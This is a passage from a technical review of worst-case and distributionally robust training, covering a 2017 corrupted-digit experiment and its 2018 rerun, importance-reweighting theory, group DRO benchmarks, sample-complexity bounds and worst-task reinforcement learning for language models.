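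The paper includes no such control for the Composite method, such as a version with all weights fixed at 1/4. Comparing the Composite method with the uniform baseline therefore mixes the effect of the adversary with the effect of processing four times as many corrupted images per step. Going from the Hybrid to the Composite method lowered the loss by 0.04 on the Pixel set and 0.11 on the Mixed set, compared with 0.01 and 0.10 from changing the weights. So on those two sets, at least half of the Composite method's advantage over uniform weights may not come from worst-case optimization.

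### Losses outside the theorem's range

Theorem 1 assumes losses between 0 and 1, and every loss in the table is above 1. The regret bound can be adapted if the adversary never sees a loss above some limit $B$. Hoeffding's lemma then gives

$$R \;\le\; \frac{\ln m}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta B^2}{8}.$$

With four corruptions, 50 rounds and the default step size of about 0.118, the right side is 0.25 for $B = 1$, close to the 0.24 in Theorem 1. It is 0.31 for $B = 2.3$ and 1.71 for $B = 10$. The paper gives no value of $B$ for its networks, and it doesn't report the measured regret, which could replace the bound.

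The losses of the individual networks are also surprisingly high for such an easy dataset. The best score in the table is about 1.25, which is the loss a network would have if it gave the correct digit a probability of 0.29 on every image. Most of the corruptions in the Pixel set are barely visible.

The ensembles provide a clue. Theorem 3 guarantees only that an ensemble is no worse than the mixture, but averaging the predictions of all 50 Composite networks lowered the loss considerably:

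| | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The networks' predictions must differ a great deal, because averaging them would change nothing if they were all uncertain in the same way. Suppose each network gives the correct digit a probability close to 1 on 83% of images and 0.0006 on the others. Its loss is then about 1.26. If different networks fail on different images, the ensemble gives the correct digit a probability of about 0.83 on every image, for a loss of 0.19. These figures are close to those for the Pixel set.

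So the networks were probably overconfident when they made mistakes. A learning rate that is too high or large starting weights could cause this, but the paper doesn't discuss the size of the losses or report error rates. None of the three NIPS reviewers asked about this. The ensemble losses imply that the ensembles' error rates are at most 27% on the Pixel set and 49% on the Background set, but these limits are too high to be of much use for digit classification.

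### Did the adversary improve the ensembles?

Chen, Lucier and colleagues conclude from the ensemble losses that combining the networks is practical for making predictions on new data. That seems right, but the losses don't show that the adversary's weights improved the ensembles. The uniform baseline also produced 50 networks in each run, and averaging their predictions would have required no further training. Neither version of the paper reports the loss of this or any other baseline ensemble.

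The omission matters because averaging had a much larger effect than reweighting. Averaging lowered the Composite method's losses by 0.92 to 1.06, while the adversary's weights lowered the Hybrid method's losses by 0.01 to 0.68. An ensemble of the uniform baseline's networks might have done nearly as well as the ensemble in the table, or it might have done clearly worse on the Background set, where the weights mattered most.

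This question is more pressing because the weights changed quickly at first and then settled, and independent runs settled on the same weights. This is also why each additional round helped less. Once the weights have settled, each call solves almost the same problem, and the networks differ mainly in their random initial parameters and batches. Averaging them is then much like averaging an ordinary ensemble trained on a better mixture of data.

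Settled weights also mean that the losses have evened out. In Algorithm 1, the ratio of two corruptions' weights is

$$\frac{w_t[i]}{w_t[j]} = \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{s<t} \big(L_i(x_s) - L_j(x_s)\big)\Big).$$

If this ratio stops changing, the two total losses are growing at the same rate. If a corruption's loss stays below the others', its weight gradually shrinks toward zero.

The formula also explains the effect of the step size. At the default step size of 0.118, one corruption has twice the weight of another when its total loss is 5.9 higher, which is 0.12 per network over 50 rounds. If the best weights are uneven, the hardest corruption therefore has to keep a higher average loss to maintain its weight. With a step size of 0.56, a total difference of 1.2, or 0.025 per network, is enough to double the weight.

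Chen, Lucier and colleagues tried this larger step size, which is 4.8 times the default, and got lower losses with both methods because the weights settled sooner. They tested only this step size and the default. The result fits the earlier derivation, in which the best step size for losses between 0 and 1 was four times the default.

Stopping after a few rounds and training one network for longer on the settled weights may not produce a network that does well on every corruption. In the example with solutions $a$, $b$ and $c$, the weights also stayed close to a fixed point while the oracle alternated between two solutions that each failed on one objective. To tell whether the digit networks behaved this way, we would need the worst-case loss of each individual network. The paper gives such figures for the best single set in the influence experiments but not for the best single network.

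### A rerun with one long training run

Cotter and colleagues, who devised the linear program for shrinking mixtures, repeated the digit experiment in 2018. They used the same kind of network and cross-entropy losses on four corrupted datasets from the 2017 paper, without saying which set of corruptions they chose. They treated the task as a constrained problem:

$$\min_{\theta,\, \xi} \; \xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_i(\theta) \le \xi \;\text{ for every } i.$$

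Each dataset has a multiplier that rises while the dataset's loss is above the common limit $\xi$ and falls while the loss is below it. The network trains on the losses weighted by these multipliers. The limit $\xi$ rises when the multipliers add up to more than 1 and falls when they add up to less, so at equilibrium they add up to 1 and act like the adversary's weights.

There was no separate oracle call for each setting of the weights. The network and the multipliers changed together during one training run of 50,000 steps, and Cotter and colleagues saved a snapshot of the network every 500 steps. The final network had therefore trained for 100 times as many steps as each network in the 2017 experiment. The comparison was ordinary training on the four datasets pooled together, with the same number of steps and snapshots. The table shows error rates in percent:

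| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Worst training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, random snapshot | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.01 | 2.52 | 1.45 |
| Pooled data, last snapshot | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| Changing weights, random snapshot | 2.04 | 2.15 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 0.70 |
| Changing weights, linear program | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 0.01 |

The last row describes a single network, the only snapshot that the linear program kept. Its worst test error was 1.67%, against 1.92% for the last network from pooled training. This comparison is better evidence for practical use than the 2017 table because it measures the errors of one usable network against those of the network most people would have trained anyway.

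The improvement is small, though. On 10,000 test images, it amounts to 25 fewer mistakes on the hardest dataset. If the two networks' mistakes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference with a standard deviation of about 19 images. (The mistakes probably overlap, which would make the comparison more precise, but the paper gives no repeated runs.)

The comparison also gives the new method an advantage, because its linear program could choose among 100 snapshots by their performance on the training data, while the baseline had to use its last one. Cotter and colleagues don't report what the linear program would have chosen from the snapshots of the pooled run. The chosen network was better than the baseline on all four datasets, by 0.25 percentage points on the hardest and 0.11 to 0.14 on the others. If the weights had only moved effort towards the hardest dataset, results on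 the others would probably have been somewhat worse, so part of the gain may come from picking a good snapshot.

Cotter and colleagues say that they did not quite match the "raw performance" of the 2017 algorithm. It is unclear what this means, since the 2017 paper reports cross-entropies and their rerun reports error rates. They also say that the two sets of results show similar patterns, which is a fair description of how the methods rank.

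### Which corruptions the guarantee covers

If the theorem's assumptions hold, including the one about the oracle, the guarantee covers every corruption on the list and every mixture of them. If a share $q_i$ of the images has corruption $i$, the expected loss is $\sum_i q_i \mathbb{E}[L_i]$, which is at most the largest of the $m$ expected losses, so the engineer doesn't need to know the shares in advance.

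Such a mixture still applies only one corruption to each image. A shrunken digit on a checkerboard is a new corruption, and a network that handles shrinking and checkerboards separately may fail on it. Chen, Lucier and colleagues mention combinations as possible objectives, and their Shrink set contains one, the digit that is both narrower and shorter. But someone has to add each combination to the list of objectives. In the Mixed set, applying two of the three real corruptions in either order gives six combinations, which raises the number of objectives from four to ten. According to Theorem 1, the number of calls needed for a given slack then grows by a factor of $\ln 10/\ln 4$, or about 1.66. A Composite step takes 2.5 times as much computation, while a Hybrid step takes about the same amount.

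The guarantee also covers only the corruptions on the list, so including 25% shrinkage guarantees nothing about 40%. Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested how far training transfers between corruptions of handwritten digits. They built MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 corruptions, such as shot noise and glass blur, and trained networks on all but one of them. Accuracy on the omitted corruption hardly improved and remained far below human performance.

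The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who tailors the change to each image. Each objective in the Pixel set averages over random noise, so it doesn't bound the damage from an attacker who searches the same range for a combination of pixel changes that fools the network. Even with a finite list, choosing a corruption separately for each image can raise the error from 25% to 100%, as in the example with evenly spread failures. Feige and colleagues' method handles such attackers but needs many more rounds.

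The method does not protect against poisoned labels, because it assumes that a corruption changes the image and leaves the label correct. If someone has relabelled a tenth of the 7s in the training set as 1s, the network lowers its loss on every objective by classifying those images as 1s. The theorem still holds, but it bounds the loss measured against the wrong labels.

The objectives in the experiment are averages over the training images, so low training loss under every corruption doesn't guarantee low loss on new images with the same corruptions. In Cotter and colleagues' rerun, the chosen network's worst error was 0.01% on the training data and 1.67% on the test data. Nearly all of the test error therefore came from imperfect generalization to new images, and very little training error remained for reweighting to reduce.

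### Corruption research in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on corruptions has mostly moved from digits to photographs, and from known corruptions to ones the network has not seen in training. The usual benchmark is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity to images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Newer benchmarks include ImageNet-C̄, which has ten other types, and ImageNet-3DCC, which has 12 that imitate distortions in a three-dimensional scene.

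The 2017 method could in principle treat each of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in ImageNet-C as an objective. Theorem 1 requires about 3.1 times as many calls with 75 objectives as with four. But each call would require training a large network, and the Composite method would process 75 versions of every photograph.

Researchers more often aim at the average, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, do explicitly. Their stated objective is

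$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c}\, \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)}\big[\ell(h(c(z); \theta),\, y)\big],$$

where the corruption $c$ is a random draw from a large family. With a finite family and fixed probabilities, this is the problem that the 2017 oracle solves in a single call.

Yang and colleagues' method concerns the network's internal features. They first measured how much each feature changes when the input is corrupted, and found that a larger share of features is stable in the early layers than in the deep ones. They then switched off half of the features in the first stage of a trained network and fitted a new output layer on clean images. Accuracy on corrupted images dropped less when they kept the stable half than when they kept the unstable half.

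The training method builds on this result. Early in training, it compares the first stage's features on clean and corrupted versions of the same images and saves the most stable group of filters, the small weight patterns that produce the features. It keeps the better half of that group and replaces the rest with copies of the better half that are shuffled and either flipped or transposed. Ordinary training then continues. The extra work adds about a third of a second to each epoch (pass through the training data) in which it happens, while a normal epoch takes 2,294 seconds.

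Yang and colleagues used the benchmark datasets only for testing. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 72.4. Accuracy on clean photographs also fell, from 75.7% to 74.5%, a trade-off they describe as consistent. In four of their configurations, the error fell on ImageNet-C but rose slightly on ImageNet-C̄, which has a different list of corruptions. With the training technique AugMix, for example, it fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C and rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C̄.

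Their tests on street scenes in real bad weather show what an average can hide. The task was to mark which parts of an image are road, car, sky and so on, and the score is the overlap with the correct regions, in percent. Here are three of the six models, before and after applying the method:

| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 63.3 → 64.1 | 13.3 → 11.0 | 49.2 → 49.5 | 46.0 → 47.8 | 43.0 → 43.1 |
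| CCNet | 61.4 → 63.6 | 8.7 → 13.9 | 49.9 → 44.5 | 45.8 → 42.9 | 41.5 → 41.2 |
| GCNet | 57.7 → 61.5 | 5.6 → 10.7 | 45.1 → 45.6 | 36.8 → 42.7 | 36.3 → 40.1 |

The method barely changed DeepLabV3+'s average score and slightly lowered CCNet's. Night was the worst condition for every model, and there the method lowered DeepLabV3+'s score but raised CCNet's considerably. Across all six models, the night score rose for four and fell for two. A worst-case objective would have put most of its weight on night scenes. However, the scores there could be poor because the images contain too little information, in which case the extra weight would be wasted.

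In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) tried to pass robustness from one network to another. They trained "teacher" networks on a simpler set of photographs, altered with the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C. A "student" network was then trained on a harder task using only clean photographs. Besides its usual loss, the student had a second loss that was low when it and the teacher treated the same pairs of images as similar.

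The test used clean photographs and four corruptions that the teachers had not trained on either: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. When the teachers had learned to recognize 10 classes and the students 100, the students' average accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points. For students based on the ResNet-18 network, it rose from 52.0% to 57.4%. Speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble other kinds of noise and blur on the training list, so this test is milder than one that leaves a whole family of corruptions out of training.

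Pogoncheff and Beyeler also compared their students with students trained directly on corrupted images. Their method recovered 32.6% of the accuracy gap between those students and ordinary ones on the 100-class task, and 16.2% when the teachers were trained on 10 classes and the students on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset. When an engineer knows the corruptions in advance, as the 2017 method assumes, training on them directly is still several times as effective as transferring robustness from a teacher.

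## Whether neural network training satisfies the oracle assumption

Chen, Lucier and colleagues assume that ordinary network training is an α-approximate oracle, but they give no value for α. The assumption is easier to test in three parts: training has to come close to the smallest possible weighted loss, different weights have to lead to different networks when the objectives conflict, and a low loss on the training data has to carry over to new data. An engineer who wants a robust network needs all three, but Theorem 1 requires only the first, because an oracle that nearly minimizes every weighted loss already responds to the weights wherever a low loss depends on doing so.

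### Whether training nearly minimizes the weighted loss

Training a large network for a long time often satisfies this part of the assumption. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on three datasets, each divided into four or six groups. The networks trained to minimize the unweighted average loss correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. Their weighted error rate is therefore at most 0.001 for any weighting of the groups. No classifier can have an error rate below zero, so the additive error is also at most 0.001. Jabbari's local search had no comparable lower bound.

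A finite α is harder to justify. If a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its final outputs lowers the cross-entropy. The loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, so only the additive version of the assumption makes sense for such networks.

The networks in the 2017 experiment were far from this regime. Each trained for only 500 steps, and their average cross-entropy was at least 1.25 even with the best method. When Cotter and colleagues trained the same kind of network for 50,000 steps, the worst training error fell to 0.01%, so the smallest possible loss was probably close to zero. The oracle's additive error in 2017 would then have been about 1, the whole range Theorem 1 allows for a loss. The reported losses are still valid measurements, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

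If training doesn't reach a loss near zero, there is usually no certificate that it satisfies the oracle assumption. Theorists who study such non-convex problems often prove a weaker property, stationarity, which means that small changes bring almost no improvement. For example, *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) trains a network with 11,978 parameters on 20 digits, each in ten candidate versions, with one weight per version. Its test measures how quickly the network and these weights become nearly stationary. A stationary network can still have a much higher loss than the best one, so stationarity doesn't provide the oracle's guarantee.

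### Why reweighting can lose its effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, using 17 weightings of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relation remained. On average, 82% of the 17 models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some noise. The effect of the weights also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

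This does not violate the oracle's guarantee. A network that fits every training example is a nearly perfect solution for any choice of weights, so τ is close to zero on the training data and one call to the oracle is enough, without any reweighting by the adversary. The weights then matter only because networks with the same training loss can perform very differently on new data, and ideally the weights would favour the more robust ones.

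*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved that changing the weights on the training examples often doesn't change the model that training produces. Suppose a linear model has three parameters, which it multiplies by the three input coordinates and sums to make a prediction. It is trained on two examples, with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and targets 3 and 0. With squared loss, each gradient step adds a multiple of each input to the parameters, and the example weights affect only the multiples. If the parameters start at zero, they therefore always have the form $(a, b, a+b)$. The only parameters of this form that fit both examples are (2, −1, 1), so training that drives the loss to zero ends there, whatever the example weights. The parameters (3, 0, 0) fit the data equally well and predict 3 instead of 2 for the input (1,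 0, 0), but training never reaches them.

The argument also works if the example weights change during training, so it covers methods in which an adversary sets them. Zhai and colleagues extended it to very wide networks, whose outputs stay close to a linear function of the parameters throughout training. If the example weights converge to positive values and the learning rate is small enough, the predictions of the reweighted network and the ordinary one eventually differ by at most a constant divided by the fourth root of the width.

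When a linear model is trained for classification with cross-entropy, its parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, briefly explain why weights don't change this direction. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and duplicates don't move the nearest examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, had worked out the theory behind Byrd and Lipton's observations.

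These theorems concern linear or extremely wide models that are trained indefinitely. Training of the 2017 digit networks stopped early enough that the adversary's weights still had an effect, lowering the loss by up to a third with the Hybrid method.

### Restoring the effect of the weights

One remedy is to prevent the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not. They were uneasy about this remedy because it makes the effect of the weights depend on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and nobody knows what strength gives the intended effect.

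The penalty also has to be strong enough to prevent a near-perfect fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues proved, for very wide networks with squared loss, that if the penalized network reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most about a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Stopping training early has a similar purpose and worked well in some experiments, but they cite two large benchmark studies in which reweighting methods mostly failed to beat ordinary training on realistic problems even with early stopping.

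Wang and colleagues instead blame the shape of the loss. Let $z$ be an example's margin, which is large when the classifier is confidently right. For large margins, cross-entropy behaves like $e^{-z}$, and a weight $w$ turns this into

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}.$$

The weight shifts the margin by only $\ln w$. Even a weight of 256 shifts it by about 5.5, which becomes negligible as margins grow. If the loss instead falls like $1/z$, the weighted loss is $w/z = 1/(z/w)$, so the weight rescales the margin and its effect persists however large the margins become.

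The right weights may be larger than expected. For two perpendicular inputs of equal length, minimizing $w/z_1 + 1/z_2$ with parameters of fixed length gives a margin ratio of $z_1/z_2 = w^{1/3}$, so making the first margin twice the second takes a weight of $w = 8$. This fits a theorem by Wang and colleagues for data in two clusters, one with $r$ times as many training examples as the other. The test error is low when the smaller cluster's weight is about $r^3$, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8. In their experiments with neural networks, the new loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

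Another remedy is to update the weights using examples the network has not trained on. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) analyses an algorithm that does this. In each round, the algorithm trains a classifier on a sample from the current mixture of distributions. It then draws fresh examples from every distribution and uses the classifier's loss on them to update the weights with Hedge. As in Algorithm 1, it outputs a uniform distribution over the classifiers from all rounds.

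With fresh examples, the adversary can find the distribution on which the classifier does worst, even if all training losses are zero. But raising that distribution's weight won't help if the weights don't affect the result of the next training run, as in the linear example. So networks that fit all their training data need one of the other remedies in addition to held-out weights.

### Group DRO

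Sagawa and colleagues combined adaptive weights with strong regularization. Their method, group DRO, updates the weights and a single network together, as in Cotter and colleagues' rerun. Each step draws a group $g$ at random and an example $(x, y)$ from it, and then makes two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

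The first update uses multiplicative weights, with the loss on one example as a noisy estimate of the group's loss. The algorithm then rescales the weights $q$ so that they add up to 1. The second update is one gradient step, scaled by the group's weight. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data, whereas the 2017 experiment trained 50 networks.

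In Algorithm 1, the learner doesn't need low regret because the oracle fully solves the problem for the current weights. One gradient step doesn't, so the proof for group DRO needs a regret bound for the learner as well, and this is where convexity comes in. Suppose the loss is convex in the parameters and at most $B_\ell$, its slope is at most $B_\nabla$, and the parameter vector's length is at most $B_\Theta$. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected worst-group loss of the *average* parameters then exceeds the best possible by at most

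$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \ln m)}{T}}.$$

With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, getting within 0.01 takes about 15 million steps. Each step uses a single example, whereas each of the 27,700 calls that Theorem 1 requires is a full training run.

Neither half of this argument holds for a neural network. Gradient steps no longer guarantee low regret, and averaging the parameters of different snapshots can produce a network that doesn't work, as in the example with two hidden units. Sagawa and colleagues instead kept the single network with the best accuracy on validation data. Their method therefore keeps the adaptive weights of the 2017 scheme, but not the oracle guarantee or the distribution over solutions.

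They also give a non-convex example, with the same losses as solutions $a$, $b$ and $c$ above, in which an exact oracle would miss the most robust solution. That solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but the minimizer of any weighted average has a worst-case loss of 1. Under some regularity conditions, however, the robust solution is a stationary point of the weighted average for some weights. Gradient steps could therefore converge to a solution like $c$ that an exact oracle never returns, though this is not guaranteed.

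Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on data where a misleading cue usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually indicate a contradiction. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group in percent. "Converged" networks trained to the end with default settings, while "tuned" ones used the penalty strength and stopping time that worked best on validation data:

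| Dataset | ERM, converged | Group DRO, converged | ERM, tuned | Fixed weights, tuned | Group DRO, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

The converged results mostly support the objection to reweighting. All these networks fit at least 99% of the training examples in every group, and group DRO improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by less than one point on CelebA and MultiNLI, though by 17 points on Waterbirds. After tuning, group DRO had clearly higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on all three datasets, and its average accuracy was only 1.4 to 3.5 points lower.

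The column for fixed weights shows the results without the adversary, when each group has the same total influence. On the two image datasets, fixed weights achieved most of the improvement, and the adversary's adaptive weights added 3.4 and 5.6 points. On MultiNLI, fixed weights did worse than ERM, and only adaptive weights helped.

Later results also vary with the data. On census data with a shift in education levels, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 8% for ERM, 56% for group DRO and 61% for its own method. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that group DRO generally corrected biased models better than retraining only the last layer, but took longer. Most of its training sets had only 800 examples. On one of them, group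 DRO raised accuracy on the minority groups from almost zero to about one half, but lowered it on the majority groups.

Group DRO protects only the groups on its list, much as the 2017 method protects only against listed corruptions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds between training and testing, and reports that most of the existing methods tested lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. Correct group labels are not always necessary, though. On five tabular benchmarks, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy of 71.8% for group DRO with the true groups and 72.6% for a newer method that estimates the groups.

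### How much data several distributions require

Whether low training loss carries over to new data depends on the number of examples and the flexibility of the class of classifiers, usually measured by its VC dimension $d$. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) proved that randomized classifiers can achieve the rate mentioned earlier, about $(d + k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total for $k$ distributions. A lower bound shows that no learner can do much better in general. For $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives 404,000 examples. Learning each distribution separately would take about $dk/\varepsilon^2$, or 4 million.

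The learner needs roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples to find a good classifier for a mixture, and roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ from each distribution to measure the classifier's loss. To achieve this rate, it must choose during training which distributions to sample from. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm keeps the main parts of the 2017 scheme: an adversary that uses Hedge, an ERM oracle and a randomized output.

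Measurement needs many examples, and this is hard to avoid even when labels are fairly clean. For a single distribution with limited label noise, the number of examples needed for learning can grow as slowly as $1/\varepsilon$. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) shows that learning across $k$ distributions still requires about $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples, unless the learner treats each distribution separately.

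For large networks, the term with $d$ makes the guarantee useless. If a class of networks can fit any labels on a training set of $n$ examples, its VC dimension is by definition at least $n$. The guarantee then requires at least $n/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is always more than $n$. With the 55,000 digit images and ε = 0.05, it would require at least 22 million. Large networks can still generalize well, as the low test errors in the digit rerun show, but the theory can't predict such results, so they have to be measured.

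Measuring a network's error rate is easier by comparison, because the number of held-out examples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network. With 10,000 held-out digits, the measured error rates under all four corruptions are within 1.6 percentage points of the true ones with probability at least 95%, by Hoeffding's inequality. For all 50 networks of a run at once, the margin is 2.1 points, so an engineer can safely use the same images to choose among them.

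Small groups are more difficult. With 56 held-out images per group, the margin for four groups is 21 points. Small groups also tend to have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. In one Waterbirds network trained by Sagawa and colleagues, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. They therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen by validation. This gave small groups more weight than their training loss alone would, and raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. The digit problem is easier in this respect because the engineer can apply every corruption to every image, so all the objectives have the same number of examples.

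### Worst-task training of language models

The same ideas now appear in reinforcement learning for language models. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and gives each answer $i$ a reward $R_i$, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. It then computes the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

and makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If all the answers to a prompt have the same reward, every advantage is set to zero and the prompt has no effect on training.

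In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model that reasons well on its weakest task. They point out that an adversary can't identify that task from the GRPO loss, because the loss is zero both when all answers are correct and when all are wrong. In fact, without further penalty terms, the loss is zero for *every* prompt until the model's parameters change, because the advantages for a prompt always add up to zero.

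They used the average reward $J_k$ on each task as the signal instead. The weights are $z_k = e^{\xi_k}/\sum_j e^{\xi_j}$, and each step changes the scores $\xi_k$ by

$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta z_k \Big(J_k - \sum_j z_j J_j\Big),$$

which raises the weight of tasks with below-average reward. They tried this on three tasks: Countdown, which asks for a target number from arithmetic on given numbers; Zebra, a kind of logic puzzle; and ARC, which requires inferring a rule from examples. The weight of the worst task quickly rose to almost 1 and stayed there until another task became the worst. After the early steps, Countdown got almost no training.

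The collapse makes sense because a single update changes the model little. In Algorithm 1, once an objective has a large weight, the next oracle call can return a solution that does well on it. But after one policy update, the worst task is usually still the worst, so its weight keeps growing. The factor $z_k$ in the formula also slows recovery. If a task has a weight of 0.01, its score rises only a hundredth as fast as it would without this factor.

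Ramesh and colleagues made two changes. The first was to replace $J_k$ in the update with $I_k + \lambda J_k$, where $I_k$ is the change in the task's GRPO objective over the latest step. $I_k$ is informative even though the objective's level is not, because it is positive when the step has made the better answers more likely. Tasks now gain weight if they are weak or have stopped improving. A large λ brings the method closer to strict worst-task training, and a small one favours balanced progress.

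The other change is a new sampler, which keeps drawing prompts until each task's share of the prompts that affect training matches its weight, or until it reaches a limit. Without this correction, ARC's share in one experiment was only about 0.45, although its average weight was about 0.80, because many ARC prompts have no effect on training.

With both changes, a model with 3 billion parameters reached a worst-task accuracy of 58.8% on the three tasks, about 28 percentage points more than with GRPO. On nine tasks, the gain was 16 points. In both experiments, the method beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces prompts that have no effect, by about 6 points. Each step took 10% longer than with DAPO, but the method reached 50% worst-task accuracy in 39 hours instead of 98.

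Most of the gain over GRPO came from the sampler. On the three tasks, GRPO had a worst-task accuracy of 30.3%. Adaptive weights alone raised this to 41.9%, but lowered the average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%. The sampler alone, with equal weights for all tasks, reached a worst-task accuracy of 54.6%. Adding adaptive weights to it contributed another 4.2 points, which is useful but much smaller than the headline figure suggests. As in group DRO, the method keeps the adaptive weights of the 2017 scheme, but replaces the oracle call with one policy update and outputs a single model.

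*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematical problems by difficulty instead of by task. The method estimates how often at least one of eight sampled answers to a problem is correct and uses this estimate to sort the problems into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. It then multiplies the advantages for each problem by the weight of its bin. The weight of bin $b$ is proportional to $e^{\eta S_b}$, where $S_b$ is a moving average of the bin's recent loss. Because $S_b$ is an average rather than a running total, and has a fixed limit, a bin's weight doesn't keep growing just because the bin stays the worst.

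The loss in $S_b$ is the GRPO loss that Ramesh and colleagues consider unreliable, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Because the advantages cancel out, the loss initially consists of the penalty alone. It is therefore doubtful that the weights measure difficulty as intended, although the bins do.

The bins also differ from the objectives in the 2017 theorem because problems move between bins as the model improves. The lowest bin by definition contains problems with a low success rate, so no model can do well on it for long. Panaganti and colleagues' guarantee assumes a convex loss and applies to the average parameters, but they report results for the best single checkpoint of each run.

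For models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of test problems with at least one correct answer out of eight rose from 50.7% to 55.7%, from 56.3% to 63.7% and from 62.0% to 67.6%, respectively. These figures cover all groups together. In a smaller study on one mathematics benchmark, worst-group accuracy with a single answer rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. Panaganti and colleagues also tested a separate method that keeps the weights on problems unchanged and samples more answers to some problems and fewer to others, keeping the average at four. It brought similar overall gains, to 56.1%, 62.3% and 67.8%, so improvements of this size do not require putting more weight on high-loss problems.
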